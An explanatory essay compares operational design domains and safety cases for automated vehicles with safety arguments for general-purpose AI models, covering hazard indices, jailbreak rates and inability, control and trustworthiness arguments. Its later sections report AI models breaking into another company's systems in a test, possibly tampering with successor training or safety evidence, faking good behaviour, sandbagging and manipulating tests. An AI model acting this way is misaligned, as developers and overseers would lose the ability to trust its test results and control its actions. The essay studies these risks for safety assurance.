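# Operational design domains and the safety of general-purpose AI models

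## How self-driving cars and AI models are judged safe

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as place, road type, speed, weather and time of day, in which a maker has designed an automated vehicle to work. Makers of self-driving cars start their argument for safety from this domain. They keep the car inside it, count the miles it drives there and test it against a library of scenarios, an organised collection of traffic situations meant to represent what the car will meet. They then set out the full argument in a document called a safety case. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to decide whether a product is safe enough to release, but their product may draft a contract for one person and answer a question about chest pain for the next.

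### Hazards, risks and faults

An invented example will help: a driverless shuttle that carries students around a university campus.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The shuttle following a van too closely is a hazard, but it causes harm only if the van brakes hard. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016), a report that six carmakers produced for the US road safety regulator, similarly defines a hazard as a state of the system that may lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. The risk of a hazard combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A shuttle that scrapes a kerb every week poses a small risk. A one-in-a-million chance per trip of killing a pedestrian is a larger risk, because at 500 trips a day it comes to about one death every five and a half years.

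Safety engineering developed to deal with failures. Engineers work down from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it (fault tree analysis), or up from a failed part to its consequences (failure modes and effects analysis). They then add backups until no single failure can produce the hazard. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers using this approach assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended.

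Driving software can fail even when nothing is broken. Suppose the low evening sun shines straight into a self-driving shuttle's camera and the software misses a student on a crossing. The wiring is intact and the code meets its specification, but cameras of that type see badly in that light. A second camera of the same type wouldn't help, because the sun would blind it too. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York for people who build such vehicles, uses bright, slanting sunlight as an example of a limit that the maker has to write down.

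The shuttle here lacks what engineers call safety of the intended functionality, which the international standard ISO 21448 covers. The term means the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits a function has even when nothing has failed. Engineers working on it mostly search for situations in which the vehicle would do the wrong thing, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### The operational design domain

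A maker whose shuttle cannot yet handle low sun can stop running it in the evening. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) lists such limits.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a maker has specifically designed a driving automation system. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

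California has put the idea into law. Section 227.02(j) of the *California Code of Regulations* used to define the ODD as the domain "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate", with geographic area, roadway type and speed range among the examples. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, and the definition is now at 227.02(mm) in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, in words close to SAE's. The examples no longer include geography, but this seems to matter little because the list is open-ended. The older wording also appears in the robotaxi company Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, which sets out the domain the DMV approved for it in November 2025.

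Another international standard, ISO 34503, gives a format for writing an ODD down. It takes its attributes from a British list, BSI PAS 1883, according to ASAM's *OpenODD*, a draft language for ODDs from an association of carmakers and their suppliers. The attributes fall under three headings, and for the shuttle the entries might read:

| Attribute | Inside the shuttle's ODD |
| --- | --- |
| Scenery | The paved roads of one campus, up to the gates |
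| Environmental conditions | Daylight with the sun well up; dry or slightly wet roads; no fog, snow or ice |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, bicycles and delivery vans; the shuttle's own speed below 25 mph |

According to Hawkins, once a maker has stated these limits, it must show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. If the maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the limits, it has to narrow them further. ASAM warns that an ODD describes the conditions the system can handle, not all those it may meet, and that no practical ODD will list everything the world contains.

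The term "operational design domain" seems to date from about 2016. The first edition of SAE International's standard J3016, in January 2014, used "driving mode" instead. Tellis and colleagues used the new term in a March 2016 report, with the example of a vehicle that may drive only on a military base, under 25 mph and in daylight. The standard's September edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), replaced many uses of "driving mode" with the new term. The revisers acknowledged the carmakers' research and also gave an example with a military base and 25 mph. The term therefore very probably reached the standard from the carmakers, though somebody may have used it earlier. Hawkins credits the definition to the 2014 edition, but SAE's account of the change contradicts this.

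SAE defines six levels of driving automation, and the level determines what happens at the edge of the ODD. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving, is in charge while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may need a person to take over at short notice, but a Level 4 system must work without that backup. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but with no ODD, so the vehicle can go wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could.

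The campus shuttle and a robotaxi are both Level 4 vehicles, but the level is a limited guide to what a vehicle can do. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International notes, because almost nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable software. Buyers can learn from the level who has to deal with problems, but they need the ODD to judge how much difficulty to expect.

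When a Level 4 vehicle has a serious failure or is about to leave its ODD, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE and California's new rules define this as a stable, stopped condition, whereas California's older rules required only a "low-risk operating condition". In fog, the shuttle might stop where it is or pull over first. Stopping carries some risk, since the vehicle could block a fire engine, but a vehicle that can no longer detect the road is usually safer stopped than moving. Its designers also know in advance what counts as being stopped.

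### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Cut down to three lines, the shuttle's might run:

- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians on the campus roads, by day, below 25 mph.
- Argument: it detects people early enough to stop before it reaches them, and it parks itself when it cannot see that far.
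- Evidence: braking measurements, detection tests in all the permitted weather, and logs from 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board.

Laying out the argument this way lets a critic challenge specific claims, for example by asking whether anyone measured the brakes on wet leaves or whether detection works for a child who crouches behind a van. A real safety case contains many such claims, and engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The claims appear as goals, strategies show how each goal splits into smaller ones, and the branches end in pieces of evidence, called "solutions". Separate boxes hold the context, including the ODD. If someone removes the condition "by day, below 25 mph", the same evidence no longer supports the claim.

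California now requires a safety case, which California DMV's new rules define as including evidence on faults, the intended function, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. The manufacturer's account of its testing may include how the tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to run a commercial service. Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Some of the provisions take effect in stages. Under the DMV's companion rules on deployment, an applicant with light vehicles must also certify that it drove its miles with a safety driver throughout the intended ODD, so a company that wants to serve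 a city centre could not qualify with miles driven only on quiet suburban streets.

### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Most such models are large language models. A developer first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the network predicts well how a text will continue. The network gains some ability to translate, program or explain chemistry by learning to predict text about those things, without the developer specifying the tasks. The developer then turns the network into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

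The developer may offer the model in its own app, sell other companies access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Customers then adapt the model by writing standing instructions for it, connecting it to documents and software tools, or fine-tuning it (training it a little more on their own data). Suppose the university with the shuttle also buys access to a model for its student help desk. The staff write a page of instructions about timetables and fees, but the underlying model can also write computer code, discuss a student's medication and do chemistry homework.

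Developers examine a model with evaluations, which are tests of what it can do and how it behaves. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In red teaming, experts act as attackers or difficult users and look for ways to make the model fail. McDermid and colleagues also list field tests in realistic but controlled conditions and assessments of long-term impact.

If tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can add safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from causing harm it could otherwise cause. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who has access. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, such as a request for bomb-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel. The comparison with cars is slightly weaker here, because pedestrians don't usually try to defeat a shuttle's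 brakes, but safeguards have to withstand people who keep rewording a request until something works.

McDermid and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, compare the two traditions to look for common ground. They distinguish downstream from upstream safety. Downstream safety is judged for one product in its context of use. For the help desk, that means asking whether it gives students the wrong exam date or responds badly to a student who writes in distress. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, before anyone has chosen a particular use. Developers ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself evade human control.

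Every step of the shuttle's safety case depends on the table of conditions. The same table is hard to draw up for the help desk. The campus and the opening hours are easy to write down, but the danger depends mostly on what students ask, and they can ask anything. The developer of the underlying model knows even less, because its customers will find uses it never planned and some users will hide their intentions. Without a stated domain, nobody can say which miles or scenarios would be representative, or when the system should stop. This leaves open how to assure safety when nobody can list the tasks, the users or the abuses.

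One view is that engineers can judge safety only for a stated use, so each product built on a model needs its own operational design domain and safety case. Another is that some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are present in the model whatever its use, so developers must test and safeguard the model itself. A third is that people should limit AI to bounded tasks, for which someone can still list the operating conditions.

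## The view that safety can be judged only for a stated use

Auditors of AI models mostly measure general properties, such as how often a model's answers are biased, without asking where anyone will use it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, criticized this practice in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote in March 2023 but posted on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. She argues that a general model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating its safety is "intractable" until somebody states an operating envelope. She proposes borrowing the ODD from self-driving cars. Her argument depends on how many uses a model has, so newer and more versatile models have, if anything, strengthened it.

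Khlaaf compares AI evaluation to aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle that might be an airliner or a speedboat. They don't need one to approve a particular aircraft, and she sees no reason why AI evaluators should have to deal with all conceivable tasks before assessing a system for one use. The comparison is a good one, but an airline doesn't need a new type certificate for each route. The stated use can therefore be fairly broad, provided that the hazards stay much the same across it.

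Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that, to an engineer, what people want from a system is a requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm the system may do even while meeting its requirements. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still endanger cyclists on the way. Alignment researchers could reply that human values include not hitting cyclists, and to that extent the dispute is about words. But that reply doesn't undermine Khlaaf's practical point that, however well meant the specification, somebody has to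 search separately for ways the system could hurt people.

### Khlaaf's ODD for AI systems

Take another invented example. A hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an assistant on it, through which patients book outpatient appointments. Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories, and the hospital might fill them in like this:

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the booking assistant |
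| --- | --- | --- |
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health: booking, moving and cancelling outpatient appointments |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or supervises the system, or whose data it handles | Adult patients and their carers; clerks who take over difficult cases; patients whose records it reads |
| Vector | The route by which a hazard enters or spreads | Free-text messages; the link to the appointments database; the supplier's updates to the model |
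| Protected characteristics | Traits on which harm often falls unequally | Age, disability, language, pregnancy |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Health records, clinic time, staff, money |

Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a human supervisor under "users and agents", including "warm body". Developers often point to a "human in the loop" without saying what this person should do, and she thinks this vagueness hides risks. For example, a booking clerk who has to approve 400 conversations a day is unlikely to catch the unsafe ones.

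Khlaaf's categories are looser than a car's ODD. The shuttle's software can check the weather against its table of conditions and stop the vehicle when the weather falls outside them. Several of Khlaaf's categories describe who might be harmed and what might be lost, so they are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits on operation.

Assessors consider the categories, alone and in combination, and list every hazard they can think of. They give each hazard a severity from 1 (death, permanent disability or comparable losses) to 4 (no lasting harm) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The pair, such as 2B, is the hazard risk index, which Khlaaf takes from a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E. The assessors then propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, and recalculate the index. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

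For the booking assistant, one hazard is that it treats an emergency as a routine request. A man writes that he would like to see a cardiologist because his chest feels tight and his left arm aches, and the assistant offers him an appointment in three weeks. The assistant has done what he asked, but he may die, so the severity is 1. If the assistant misses one emergency in 20 when the hospital tests it on old messages, the frequency is C, "occasional", which in one of Khlaaf's examples covers rates from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The index is then 1C. The hospital might require that, when a message mentions a symptom on the emergency list, the assistant show the emergency number and pass the message to a nurse within two minutes instead of offering an appointment. If that reduces the misses to one in 2,000, the index drops to 1D.

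The assistant may also misread dates and clinic names more often in Somali than in English, and send patients to the wrong clinic. The assessors would probably notice this hazard while going through the protected characteristics. A consequential error that affects many people has severity 2, so with one wrong booking in 50 the index is 2C. The hospital could require the assistant to repeat the clinic, date and time in the patient's language and wait for the patient to confirm them. The hospital could also take Somali out of the ODD until the error rate falls, and have an interpreter handle those messages, much as the maker of the shuttle might stop running it in the evening.

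Engineers have since begun to write ODDs outside the car industry. A 2025 German specification defines one for AI on railways, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes the ODD as a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks. Most of these ODDs are for AI with a particular job, such as finding faulty welds in photographs, so the conditions are much easier to list than they would be for a chatbot.

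### From a model's failures to a product's hazards

The hospital did not train its model and would like to know what the developer has already learned about it. McDermid and colleagues examine how the developer could pass on that knowledge. This is difficult because the two sides reason differently. Safety engineers trace causes. They might find that the assistant offered a late appointment because it missed a symptom, and that it missed the symptom because the patient had mentioned it three messages earlier. Model developers evaluate capabilities and adjust the model when they don't like the results. A high score on medical exam questions is encouraging for the hospital, but it doesn't identify any of the causes of such a failure.

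The causes of harm and the remedies also change with the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it handles frail people, so its makers have to limit the force it uses. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to disable it before they approach it.

To connect the two kinds of knowledge, McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team reviews a design using prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". Developers would add prompts based on the general ways AI models fail. One is distributional shift, which happens when a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the team would ask whether the road signs differ in meaning or in size, since smaller signs are legible only from closer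 up. The hospital's team would ask whether patients write in ways the model rarely saw in training, such as using a local word for a pain. McDermid and colleagues call this proposal speculative, and the prompts would have to become much more specific before a hospital could use them.

They also warn against using one model to guard another. The hospital might have a second model check the assistant's replies for missed emergencies. If both models learned from the same data, or are adapted from the same underlying model, they may well miss the same emergencies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood knocks out both a pump and its backup. Ordinary software that checks for a list of symptoms is crude, but it fails for different reasons than the model does.

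Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, build their approach on such guards. They don't believe anyone understands the inside of a trained model well enough for strong assurance, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. For driving, they propose "micro-ODDs", narrow circumstances that each have their own guard. Radar with emergency braking suits dense traffic. On a highway, a guard that reduces speed, using cameras that cover the road further ahead, would brake less abruptly and raise fewer false alarms. A separate detector recognises the circumstance and selects the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think similar designs can work for general-purpose systems, though with less assurance, because the hazards are less well defined. Stating a use also helps with these systems, because it shows which questions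 the underlying model never needs to receive. They give the example of a medical advice system, whose builder should make it impossible to send the model questions about chemical weapons.

A safety case has to combine all these pieces in one argument. McDermid and colleagues sketch one made of modules, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) develops it further. "BIG" stands for balanced (safety alongside privacy, fairness and other values), integrated (social and technical arguments in one structure) and grounded (in established safety practice). The top module is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. It rests on an argument about the whole system, including the staff, which rests on arguments about the models. One module covers models trained for a specific purpose and another covers general-purpose models, with a link for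 products that combine the two. The hospital would argue that its booking system is safe, and the developer would supply the part about the general-purpose model, with evidence from evaluations and red teaming.

Habli and colleagues' best evidence for this approach comes from intensive care. Researchers had trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. They identified sudden dose changes as a hazard because these can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 dosing decisions, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. A general accuracy score might well not have revealed this problem. The researchers then changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for large dose changes to its training objective and retrained it, and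 the figure fell to 8%.

However, that model was built for one job. A hospital that rents a general model cannot change its training objective, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that builders of such products also cannot reduce hazards by choosing the training data. Habli and colleagues also accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are a concern in any context. They want developers to make sure that models don't show these capabilities, but would speak of safety risk only once someone has decided where the model will be used.

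### Misuse and context

Context also affects how to read a jailbreak rate. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while jailbreaks in the evaluations of the time succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the grades that engineers give to safety functions. The lowest grade allows a function to fail at most 10% of the times it has to act, so refusals that attackers get round 30% of the time would not meet it.

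The figures measure different things, though, since a jailbreak rate covers only deliberate attempts. McDermid and colleagues add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' frameworks largely leave out. A patient who tricks the booking assistant into writing a rude limerick does little harm, but even one success is unacceptable if the same trick opens other patients' records.

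Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker needn't show to the model. A model could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. Providers can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which give them far more information than a single request.

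Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make exceptions to their claim that safety is not a model property. They say child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text are a problem however they are used, so building refusals into the model makes sense. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it, which is compatible with most of their view.

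Narayanan and Kapoor support Khlaaf only in part. They explain why tests of a model alone can't show whether a use is safe, but their example also poses a problem for relying on stated uses. Even if the maker of a marketing tool wrote a flawless ODD and a complete list of hazards, a phisher could still subscribe and use the tool for phishing.

### Can anyone estimate the likelihoods?

Khlaaf's index requires a frequency for every hazard, but she doesn't specify how to find it. Hardware engineers can use the measured failure rates of parts, but software fails because of flaws in its design. With a trained model, even the design doesn't fully determine behavior, because the design "determines only how it learns, not what it learns".

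The booking assistant gets the same index, 1C, whether it misses one emergency in 20 or one in 900, because both rates are "occasional". If four patients a week describe an emergency, the hospital overlooks about ten emergencies a year at one in 20, and about one every four years at one in 900.

For a single use, testing can narrow the range. Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistically valid tests may be enough for products that need only modest confidence, although the usual benchmarks don't qualify. But ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than one in 2,000 emergencies, the hospital would have to test it on about 6,000 genuine emergency messages without a miss. At four a week, those messages would take 29 years to collect. The hospital could pool messages with other hospitals or invent some, but invented messages may be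 easier than the ones patients write.

Even a good estimate of risk has to be compared with a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that society must first decide, through democratic bodies, how much risk it accepts, and that developers should not set the threshold themselves. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise judges AI developers' safety cases against practice in safety-critical industries.

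Bloomfield and Rushby would use human performance to set a tolerable failure rate, and the sepsis researchers also compared their model with clinicians. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that standard, at least for defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The hospital would probably ask how often its booking clerks overlook a heart attack, which seems reasonable as long as it also checks whether the assistant fails a different group of patients than the clerks do.

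### How many assessments, and by whom?

Khlaaf asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, but doesn't say how many assessments that would require. She lists 17 fields of application, and health alone would include both the booking assistant and the sepsis model, which have few hazards in common. If 5,000 companies each built a product on the same model, and each assessment took one person eight weeks, the total would be about 770 years of work. No single regulator could do that. If each company assessed its own product, it would need only eight weeks of one person's time, which doesn't look excessive for a product that patients depend on.

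Bloomfield and Rushby would match the required confidence to the severity of the hazards, so many products would need less assurance. The safety case for a tool that converts knitting patterns might take a page. For the most critical aircraft electronics, they say that assurance typically costs more than development. A modular safety case would save work because the developer could write the part about the general model once, but more would then depend on that part. It may also be hard to write, since McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to assess even an electric motor without knowing its use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general model should perhaps have stronger assurance than any one product built on it, because it faces more demands, even though assuring it seems harder.

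Small companies may have nobody who can carry out a hazard analysis, and some of the work must be repeated whenever the developer changes the model. McDermid and colleagues concede that analysis by hand is "intractable" at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. Khlaaf uses the same word to argue against assessing the general model. McDermid and colleagues hope for better tools, and suggest using general-purpose AI to search for ways such models fail. That could conflict with their own objection to using one model to guard another.

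Regulators would struggle as well. A maritime authority can judge an AI that plans voyages, but McDermid and colleagues say it has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks beyond shipping. They propose that national AI regulators advise specialised regulators and focus on cases where people use a general model directly.

Direct use is the hardest case for this view because nobody has declared a use to assess. Someone who opens a chat app may ask for a recipe and then for a contract. Khlaaf's position implies that the developer should list the uses it vouches for and claim safety only for those, just as carmakers make no safety claim for roads outside the ODD. But a request for help with a poison would fall outside every listed use, and the model might still answer it.

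## The view that some dangers belong to the model whatever its use

Someone who wants help with a poison will ignore a model's declared use, and can ask a hospital's booking assistant as easily as a chat app. Many frontier model researchers, and the companies that build these models, therefore conclude that developers must find out what a model can do before anyone discusses its intended use.

Declared uses matter even less if a model is stolen. A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the hospital's instructions or the supplier's filters. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a thief may also be able to remove the safeguards the developer trained into it. Unlike a stolen robotaxi, a stolen model can run on as many computers as the thief can rent.

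A model can also do damage before there is any product, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into another company's systems during an internal test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a less visible danger, that AI systems doing much of a developer's work could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence staff use to judge safety. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so an assessor who waited for a stated use would never examine it.

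### From unacceptable outcomes to an argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They modelled the steps on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model wants to release a new version through a public app and to business customers who may fine-tune it.

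1. The developer describes everything it will deploy, including the copies of the model, the filters and the staff who review suspicious conversations, and the setting in which all this will operate.
2. It replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a user making a biological weapon or the weights leaving the company's servers.
3. It defends its assumptions about the setting, for instance that the servers are secure and that business customers will keep to the terms of service.
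4. It divides the whole into smaller parts, such as one copy of the model together with its filter.
5. It looks for ways in which each part could bring about an unacceptable outcome by itself, and argues that the probability is low enough.
6. It does the same for parts in combination. A user might, for example, collect one harmless-looking step of a recipe from each of ten copies.

Clymer and colleagues take the setting into account at the first step. But a public chat app is open to everyone with an internet connection, and the developer works back from the worst outcomes instead of forward from an intended use. The paper gives a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of a limit, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues would also have independent experts write an opposing "risk case", because reviewers of a safety case may not notice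 a threat that the developer left out.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) discuss safety cases mainly as a basis for deciding whether to release a model. The developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. Most developers already have a general policy on dangerous models, but a safety case covers one system, and its writers must justify the policy as well as show that they followed it. If the policy allows the release of any model that fails a certain chemistry test, they must explain why failing that test shows that a model is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to fixed rules for the riskiest systems because they expect rules to go out of date quickly. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics in other industries say safety cases give false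 assurance.

Buhl and colleagues differ from Khlaaf mainly over the scope of a safety case. They use "operational context" to mean roughly who can use the model and in what ways, which will often be open-ended use by the public. They admit that nobody can assess every scenario in a scope this wide, and that developers may have to fall back on narrower cases for specific applications. One limit in their sample case resembles the edge of an ODD, though it restricts how far the model may drift from the version tested rather than where it may operate. The case stays valid only until outsiders' improvements to the model exceed a safety margin, such as a year's expected progress in prompting and software tools. After that, the developer must write a new one.

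### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four families, and explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A sound inability argument covers stolen weights and all undeclared uses, which makes it the most attractive of the four arguments when the model is general-purpose.

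The robber may be in jail: a control argument is that restrictions around the model prevent a catastrophe that it could otherwise cause.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do great harm and argues that it reliably won't. The usual evidence is good behaviour in a wide range of tests, but behaviour may change after release, when users will together spend far more effort on jailbreaks than the testers did. Tests can also miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations would probably never show up in 100,000 tests, but at 100 million conversations a day it would occur about ten times daily. A model might also fake good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity, and Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental advances in research.

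Finally, in a deference argument, people accept an AI adviser's judgement that a system is safe because the adviser has proved at least as reliable as human experts. Somebody must first establish that the adviser is honest, so deference depends on an argument from trustworthiness.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start by arguing from inability and to need the other families of argument as models improved. By 2026 this had partly happened. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests from July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Anthropic can therefore still argue from inability about novel weapons, but it depends on safeguards for known ones.

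The remaining inability argument takes a lot of work to maintain. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants, and concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for this threshold that the outside reviewers know of, on designing RNA sequences, dates from May 2026.

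Safeguards protect only where they are switched on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The gap would have mattered little if the models had been unable to help with such weapons.

Developers now combine several families of argument to address harm that a model might do on its own initiative. Anthropic expects arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on the model's limited abilities at first, and later to need monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" earlier. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so its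 confidence in its models' trustworthiness has fallen as they have become more capable. Deference seems to play little formal part so far.

### A template for hacking

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a broad claim that can't be tested directly and replace it, level by level, with narrower claims until they reach a test score.

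| Level | What the developer claims |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The model poses no unacceptable risk. |
| 1 | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. (Weapons and loss of control need their own cases.) |
| 2 | Neither familiar nor novel kinds of cyberattack make the risk unacceptable. |
| 3 | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure. |
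| 4 | It stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding security flaws and one for exploiting them. |
| 5 | The tasks and pass marks are good indicators of success in real attacks. |
| 6 | The ways of testing, such as letting the model work alone or with a person, cover the danger. |
| 7 | The model scored below the pass marks, and the testers got the best out of it. |

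Level 3 is one "risk model", a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer would list several risk models and test at least the easiest. The assumption is that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This is plausible when the attackers are beginners, but seems weaker for experts, who may be stuck on a single difficult step.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Suppose that apprentices with a search engine solve 40 of 100 tasks, while non-experts solve 12 without the model and 21 with it. The model helps the non-experts, but they still do worse than the apprentices, so the developer can claim that the model passes level 4.

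A critic could still argue that the score understates what the model can do. The testers may have chosen tasks that the model does badly, perhaps under commercial pressure, or stopped trying to improve its performance too early. Goemans and colleagues want testers to try better prompts, add software tools and fine-tune the model until further effort brings little improvement. They also want outsiders to review the records. Even then, a government with a private collection of security flaws might train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

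The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Two years later, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet its own standard on sabotage, partly because models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

Developers cannot test for novel attacks, because nobody knows what they would look like. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and be ready to take the model offline. They note that harm may spread faster than anyone can react, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a popular product. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

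Suppose non-experts using the next version of the model solve 70 of the 100 tasks. The claim at level 4 is then false, and level 3 loses its support, which nothing else in the template can replace. The developer can no longer argue from these tests that the model is incapable. The model still may not be dangerous, since a power company's network may be much harder to attack than a practice system. The developer can look for harder tasks that better represent real attacks or move to another family of argument.

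Evaluators eventually run out of harder tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nobody could honestly make an inability argument about cyberattacks for that model. Clymer and colleagues had foreseen this problem, rating tests of dangerous abilities as strong evidence for weak models but poorly suited to very capable ones, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of those abilities.

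The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, began preparing for this in 2024. Some of its staff worked on the cyber template. Its wider programme covers safety cases for models more advanced than those of 2024, especially cases about autonomy and loss of human control. It set out to write "sketches" and have others look for flaws in them. A sketch is a detailed outline of part of a safety case and includes guesses about evidence nobody has yet. The institute's partners included two frontier developers, as well as Apollo Research for methods of examining a model's internals and Redwood Research for control.

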